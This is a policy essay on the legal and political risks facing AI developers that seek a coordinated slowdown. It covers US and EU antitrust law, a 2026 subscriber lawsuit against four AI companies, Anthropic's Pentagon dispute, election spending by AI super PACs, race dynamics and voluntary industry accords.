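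Conditional remarks do not always lead to liability. In 2008 the head of the airline AirTran told investors that it could charge for a first checked bag but preferred to let a larger rival go first. Delta introduced a fee within weeks, and AirTran followed. Passengers sued, and after years of litigation the courts found too little evidence of an agreement between the airlines.

Anthropic's statement looks less like an invitation to collude than Valassis's because it named no date, model or rival, depended on a means of verification that did not exist, and appeared in an essay on public policy. But the details that would make such an offer more convincing to officials would also make it look more like an invitation to collude. A developer can avoid much of this problem by putting the details in a proposed law addressed to Congress.

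### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for Northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Their single claim, under section 1, is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want a court order ending the alleged agreement and three times their losses, the usual award to successful private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases.

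The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and same-day replies from Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptances. They also allege private coordination in a working group that had met regularly since July. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

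According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the "shortcut" of agreeing to do it together. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also do not say the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

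Their theory of harm is that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it should. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month and an agreement makes each subscription worth 5 percent less. Together the subscribers lose $120 million a year, and after trebling the companies could owe $360 million for each year. American law also lets plaintiffs collect the whole sum from any one member of a conspiracy, so a company that played a small part could have to pay all of it.

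All four companies had received the complaint by 3 October, and their responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December and had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

The companies have several defences. Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting evaluators, and Musk promised nothing. The companies named no speed, date or model, and a court may dismiss a complaint that doesn't plausibly allege an actual agreement. They can also argue that petitioning immunity protects much of the essay as a request to government.

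The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. They concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product on sale, and they would need to estimate how fast AI would have improved without it. That will be difficult because, by Amodei's account, AI was advancing drastically faster during this period than before. Their request for a court order against future harm avoids some of this problem.

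The private meetings could be more damaging than the public statements, because nobody outside knows what the companies discussed there. The meetings may well have been lawful if they were about how to test models, but the plaintiffs would have a much better case if the companies discussed when to train or release them. If the judge lets the lawsuit proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' emails and question executives under oath. They could then also bring up Anthropic's later six-week delay. Anthropic announced it alone, which is the kind of restraint the plaintiffs say they accept, but they might argue that it was Anthropic's part of an agreement with the other companies.

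### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his essay as saying that the US government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Stan explains that the plaintiffs now present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

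Both men could be right about different parts of Amodei's plan. A company can admit evaluators without its rivals' agreement, and companies would take only a modest legal risk by sharing much of what they learn about safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement on how fast to improve models is much riskier, and Altman's answer doesn't remove that risk.

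Officials have been hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while also asking for permission to agree on limits. The companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration called their bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some opponents of monopoly agree, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

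Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable but not conclusive, because both a cartel and a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown but expected Congress to take years to pass a law would want an exemption. Officials could better tell them apart by the terms, since a sincere company should accept government observers, published agreements and an early expiry date.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned of the "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to weighing safety against competition, citing the engineers'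 case. A third preferred that the government regulate the companies, arguing that they had shown they lacked the incentive to control the risks themselves. At least one would accept an exemption. The panel is too small and too carefully chosen to predict how judges will rule, but its members' reluctance to support an exemption is notable because the Chamber picked them from across the political spectrum.

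### How government could remove the risk

| Measure | Who decides | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Could it cover a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring a slowdown | Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Law exempting agreements | Congress | Yes, within its terms | If Congress says so |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President and attorney general | It gives companies a defence | Only for national defence |
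| Guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | No | They could explain how the agencies would judge one |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | No | Only the plan described in the request |

A law requiring every developer to slow down would be the simplest solution. Felstead points out that companies obeying a legal duty are not conspiring with each other. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1986, when landlords in Berkeley, California, claimed that the city's rent limits amounted to price-fixing. The landlords would have broken the law if they had agreed on the same limits among themselves, but the city had imposed the limits, so there was no such agreement.

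The government itself has to impose the rule, though. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to raise its price and later said that federal officials had known about the plan and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore not protect a side agreement about speed. Similarly, California could set a waiting period itself, but if it let the companies choose one together, state officials would have to actively supervise the result.

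An antitrust exemption would legally protect developers that discuss or agree to a slowdown, but it wouldn't require any of them to join the agreement or stay in it. Courts won't enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so today a company that broke a pact to slow down would owe its partners nothing. With an exemption, the companies might be able to sign an enforceable contract with heavy damages for cheating. Those damages would discourage cheating much as a legal penalty would, but only among developers that chose to sign.

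Congress has considered narrower protection. Senators tried to add a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, September 2026). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect companies that work together on AI security risks. Protection for sharing information about cyberattacks would not necessarily cover an agreement to train more slowly.

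Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might protect AI developers that agree with one another to slow down. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. Unlike most of the act, the section has no expiry date. The president would have to want a slowdown, and the attorney general would have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose.

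The antitrust agencies can act without Congress or the president. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Several respondents to their public inquiry asked for protection for joint safety work, according to Felstead. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the agencies that collaboration in AI can help competition. But it also listed restricting output and suppressing innovation among the harms to look for, and a coordinated slowdown would deliberately do both.

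Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would help, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. If the four companies had obtained one before September, the subscribers could still have sued. Companies planning a real slowdown would therefore need a statute. Guidance is best suited to work that is probably lawful already, such as the joint testing and information sharing that Felstead (2025) wants to encourage in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

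### How European law differs

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly names agreements that "limit or control" technical development. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a firm agreement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, more than three times the maximum under the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models.

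The European Commission has punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had been allowed to cooperate on technical matters but went too far, and AI developers with a joint safety group might run a similar risk.

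But the EU treaty contains a general exception that US law lacks. An agreement is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to society from lower pollution as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills.

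AI developers could argue that a temporary slowdown lets them build safer products and protects their customers along with everyone else. They would have to prove each condition themselves, and it would be difficult to show that the slowdown goes "no further than necessary" while nobody knows how much delay safety research needs. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance doesn't bind national courts.

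European governments can't excuse a cartel by encouraging it, either. Irish beef processors agreed to cut capacity by a quarter after a government task force recommended shrinking the industry. In 2008, the EU's highest court ruled that the plan's purpose was to restrict competition. Companies escape liability only when the law leaves them no choice. In Europe as in America, a developer that wants its rivals to slow down is much safer asking the government for a compulsory rule than arranging a voluntary agreement with them.

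## How an attempt can backfire

Asking the government for a slowdown is legally safe, but it can still do more harm than saying nothing. Officials may punish the company that spoke up, and opponents may organise against the rule it wants. A government that hears how powerful AI is becoming may decide to build it faster. A voluntary promise may satisfy people who would otherwise press for a law.

### Retaliation

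A government can punish a company without passing a new law, because officials already decide who gets contracts and licences. The company loses business, and its competitors see what happens when a company quarrels with the government.

The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began over limits on military use and had nothing to do with a slowdown. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors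 in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), the majority found that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act allowed the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds.

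On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that the government could punish any American company for refusing a Pentagon demand. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

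The ruling could matter to a company that wants a slowdown. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A supplier that might delay or withdraw a model on safety grounds poses a similar problem for the military, though no court has applied the argument to that situation.

Even so, the dispute is weak evidence that asking for a slowdown leads to punishment, because Anthropic had refused a customer's terms rather than asked Congress for a rule. The Fable 5 order in June is no clearer, since Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The September essay on pacing angered President Trump, but he responded mainly with words. He had dinner with Amodei at the White House on 27 September, and Anthropic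 signed the Accord two days later.

Old quarrels can still make a later request harder. Before that dinner, Amodei's opponents sent the White House a document attacking him. It used the Pentagon dispute as a "clear example" of his distrust of Trump, according to Constantin's *Let’s go and let’s win* (2026).

Anthropic could afford the fight because the entire Pentagon contract was worth about 1.2 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. That revenue was $16.3 billion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?* A smaller developer that depended on government work might not survive the same treatment. The designation also didn't silence Anthropic's large competitors, as Altman and Musk both endorsed pacing in September.

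### Organised opposition

A slowdown would cost other developers and their investors money, which gives them a reason to work together against it. They can discredit the person asking for it, pay for election campaigns, and seek a federal law that overrides state laws.

Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei himself. One of Trump's political advisers, who did not work for the White House, wrote a memo linking him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has close ties to AI safety research. The memo circulated in the White House in September. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), it accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". Amodei denies belonging to the movement. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump put fears about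 AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

Such attacks make agreeing with Amodei look like disloyalty to the president, whatever the evidence about AI. But some Republicans in close races broke with Trump. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI".

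Opponents of regulation within the industry had begun organising much earlier. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

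| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| South Carolina Senate election | Two groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" |

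Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. His defeat could have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring AI laws. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher, who beat him, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future also struggled to raise money. It reported no new donations between July and September, when AI companies' employees and executives began calling for pacing. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Groups on the other side kept spending, including a new one, Tomorrow Together, which spent $4 million. So the opposition's main campaign group was losing support as the companies' requests became more ambitious.

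Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November general election, mostly in safe seats, where a high win rate proves little. For example, the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future entered that month, and judges that groups favouring safety rules "won big".

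In the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the vote, the crypto and AI industries had together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. But about $170 million of their $250 million came from crypto groups, so these figures are poor evidence of how voters feel about AI.

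The Democrats' large victory also makes the results hard to interpret, because most Republicans lost whether supporters or opponents of AI regulation funded them. Hashim and colleagues reported before the election that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a *New York Times* and Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. However, someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without wanting companies to train their models more slowly.

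In one September poll, 60 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down to make it safe, even if China got ahead. But AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered to voters. A member of Congress can therefore oppose a slowdown without losing many votes, unless AI becomes more important to the public.

The campaign to override state laws has also met resistance. *As the US Midterms Approach* points out that Trump's order against those laws challenged voters in Republican states such as South Dakota as well as in California. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

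The opposition may still recover. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and Hashim and Irwin expect it to regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own AI bill before the new Congress meets in January. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) warn in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the Democrats may also divide over what to pass, because their victory brought in many types of Democrat with little consensus.

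### Racing to build it first

People who warn about AI usually claim that it is both powerful and dangerous. An official who accepts only that it is powerful will want to build it before anyone else does. President Trump has responded in roughly this way. He told a technology conference in September that "the robots will not be taking over", and two weeks later predicted that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Hours before his dinner with Amodei, he summed up his position as "Let's go and let's win."

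A warning can have this effect even on an official who accepts both claims. In the earlier model of two sides racing to build superintelligence, a side does better by breaking a mutual pause when the chance of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe (*D*) is nine times as bad as winning (*W*) is good. Suppose a warning raises an official's estimate of the danger from 8 to 20 percent, but also convinces the official that winning is worth three times as much. The threshold rises to 3/(3 + 9), or 25 percent, so the official still prefers to race. If the warning had raised only the estimate of danger, the official would have preferred the pause.

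Evidence that developers can't control their models should make a stronger case for a slowdown than evidence of what the models can do, because a country gains nothing from being first to build a technology it can't control.

AI companies helped teach officials to see AI development as a race. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, but also that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In a submission the same month, Anthropic supported maintaining American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment". Abiri cites these statements as examples of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the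 AI race.

Abiri finds the same belief in government policy. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, calling it a threat to American technological leadership, and ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Abiri also says that the United States pressed its allies to deregulate, and that rivalry has reduced international agreements to statements of principle.

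Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest, though they talk more about its risks. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called it a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips, while warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". A 2023 draft of China's rules on generative AI would have required licences for all such services, but the final version dropped this requirement, possibly because of competition. A request for restraint in one country can also look like a hostile act in another. In September 2026 Chinese state media treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

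Abiri shows that officials and companies use the race as an argument against regulation. It is harder to show that the race changed their decisions, because a company that dislikes a rule, or a president who dislikes regulation, would oppose the rule anyway. According to Basu, Trump favoured faster AI development from the start. If so, the companies' warnings in 2026 gave him something to argue against but did not cause his policy.

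Competition has not weakened regulation everywhere. The Senate voted down a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though supporters said America would lose to China without it. The European Union gained new powers over AI developers in August 2026, and China kept its security assessments. Claude Mythos Preview is a better counterexample, because the demonstration of this powerful and dangerous model led the Trump administration to expand testing. Officials can want to win the race and still want some control over what their own companies release.

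### Voluntary promises in place of law

A company that offers to slow down gives officials an excuse not to require it. After Amodei's September essay, Trump's adviser David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and pace themselves. Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop instead of asking the government for regulation. According to Basu, Sacks treated the problem as solved when six companies signed the White House Accord two weeks later.

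*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can use voluntary restraint to prevent a law. In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a compulsory standard. Companies can deter them by cutting just enough pollution that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

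Suppose a law would be worth 10 to its supporters and a campaign to pass it would cost them 4. Their net gain would be 6, so companies can prevent the campaign with voluntary measures worth slightly more than 6 to them. Both sides gain, because the supporters save the cost of campaigning and the companies avoid the stricter law. Companies can offer less when it is harder for the public to organise. If a campaign would cost 9, for example, they need to offer only slightly more than 1.

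Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea with American data on releases of toxic chemicals in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They used membership of conservation groups in each state to measure how likely regulation was. Companies cut their releases more where membership was higher, as the model predicts.

This is good evidence that the threat of regulation encourages voluntary restraint, but it doesn't directly show that the restraint prevented any laws. States with many conservationists may also have had stricter inspectors, or customers who cared more about pollution, and either could have led companies to cut their releases.

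The model fits AI only partly. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, but an AI company can drop a promise as soon as the pressure eases, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Supporters of a law who give up their campaign in return for such a promise could end up with neither the law nor what the company promised.

In other respects, AI companies would find a law harder to prevent than it is in the model. The Accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so it gives people who want a slowdown no reason to stop campaigning. They have already done much of the work of organising, since campaign groups, donors and draft bills now exist. But the Accord might satisfy people who mainly wanted outside audits, which would leave those who want a slowdown with fewer allies.

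So far the Accord hasn't visibly reduced the pressure for a law. Democrats put forward many proposals in the weeks around the signing. In early October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much of technology policy, supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue. In November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. But the elections and new evidence about the speed of AI research also encouraged these efforts, so nobody can tell whether the pressure would have been even greater without the Accord.

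The Accord may have more influence on President Trump, who could cite it to justify vetoing a law as unnecessary. In October his new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by the director of national intelligence, commissioned a report on AI risks and began work on a system for reporting incidents. The report and the system could prepare the way for a law or become another reason to postpone one.

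A company could make its voluntary promises less likely to substitute for legislation by giving them an expiry date and publishing the law it wants in their place. Anthropic attached no such condition when it signed the Accord.

### Who bears the harm

| | Harm to the company | Harm to the cause of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Lost contracts and customers | Other companies may be afraid to ask for rules |
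| Organised opposition | Attacks on its leaders and the cost of campaigning | Weak federal rules that override stricter state laws |
| Racing | Little, and governments may buy more of its models | Fewer safety rules, at home and abroad |
| Voluntary promises | Little, and it avoids a binding rule | No law, and no penalty for breaking the promise |

A company has a strong reason to avoid retaliation, because retaliation mostly hurts the company itself. It has much less reason to worry about racing or about a promise that replaces a law, since either could make it richer. Even a developer that sincerely wants regulation can make these mistakes, because the damage won't show up in its finances.

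Reducing one of the two kinds of harm can also increase the other. Signing a weak voluntary agreement is a good way to repair relations with an angry president, but it gives him a reason to reject the law the company wants. Refusing would keep up the pressure for a law but expose the company to more retaliation. Independent scientists and campaign groups have no government contracts to lose, so they are better placed than the company to say publicly that such an agreement isn't enough.
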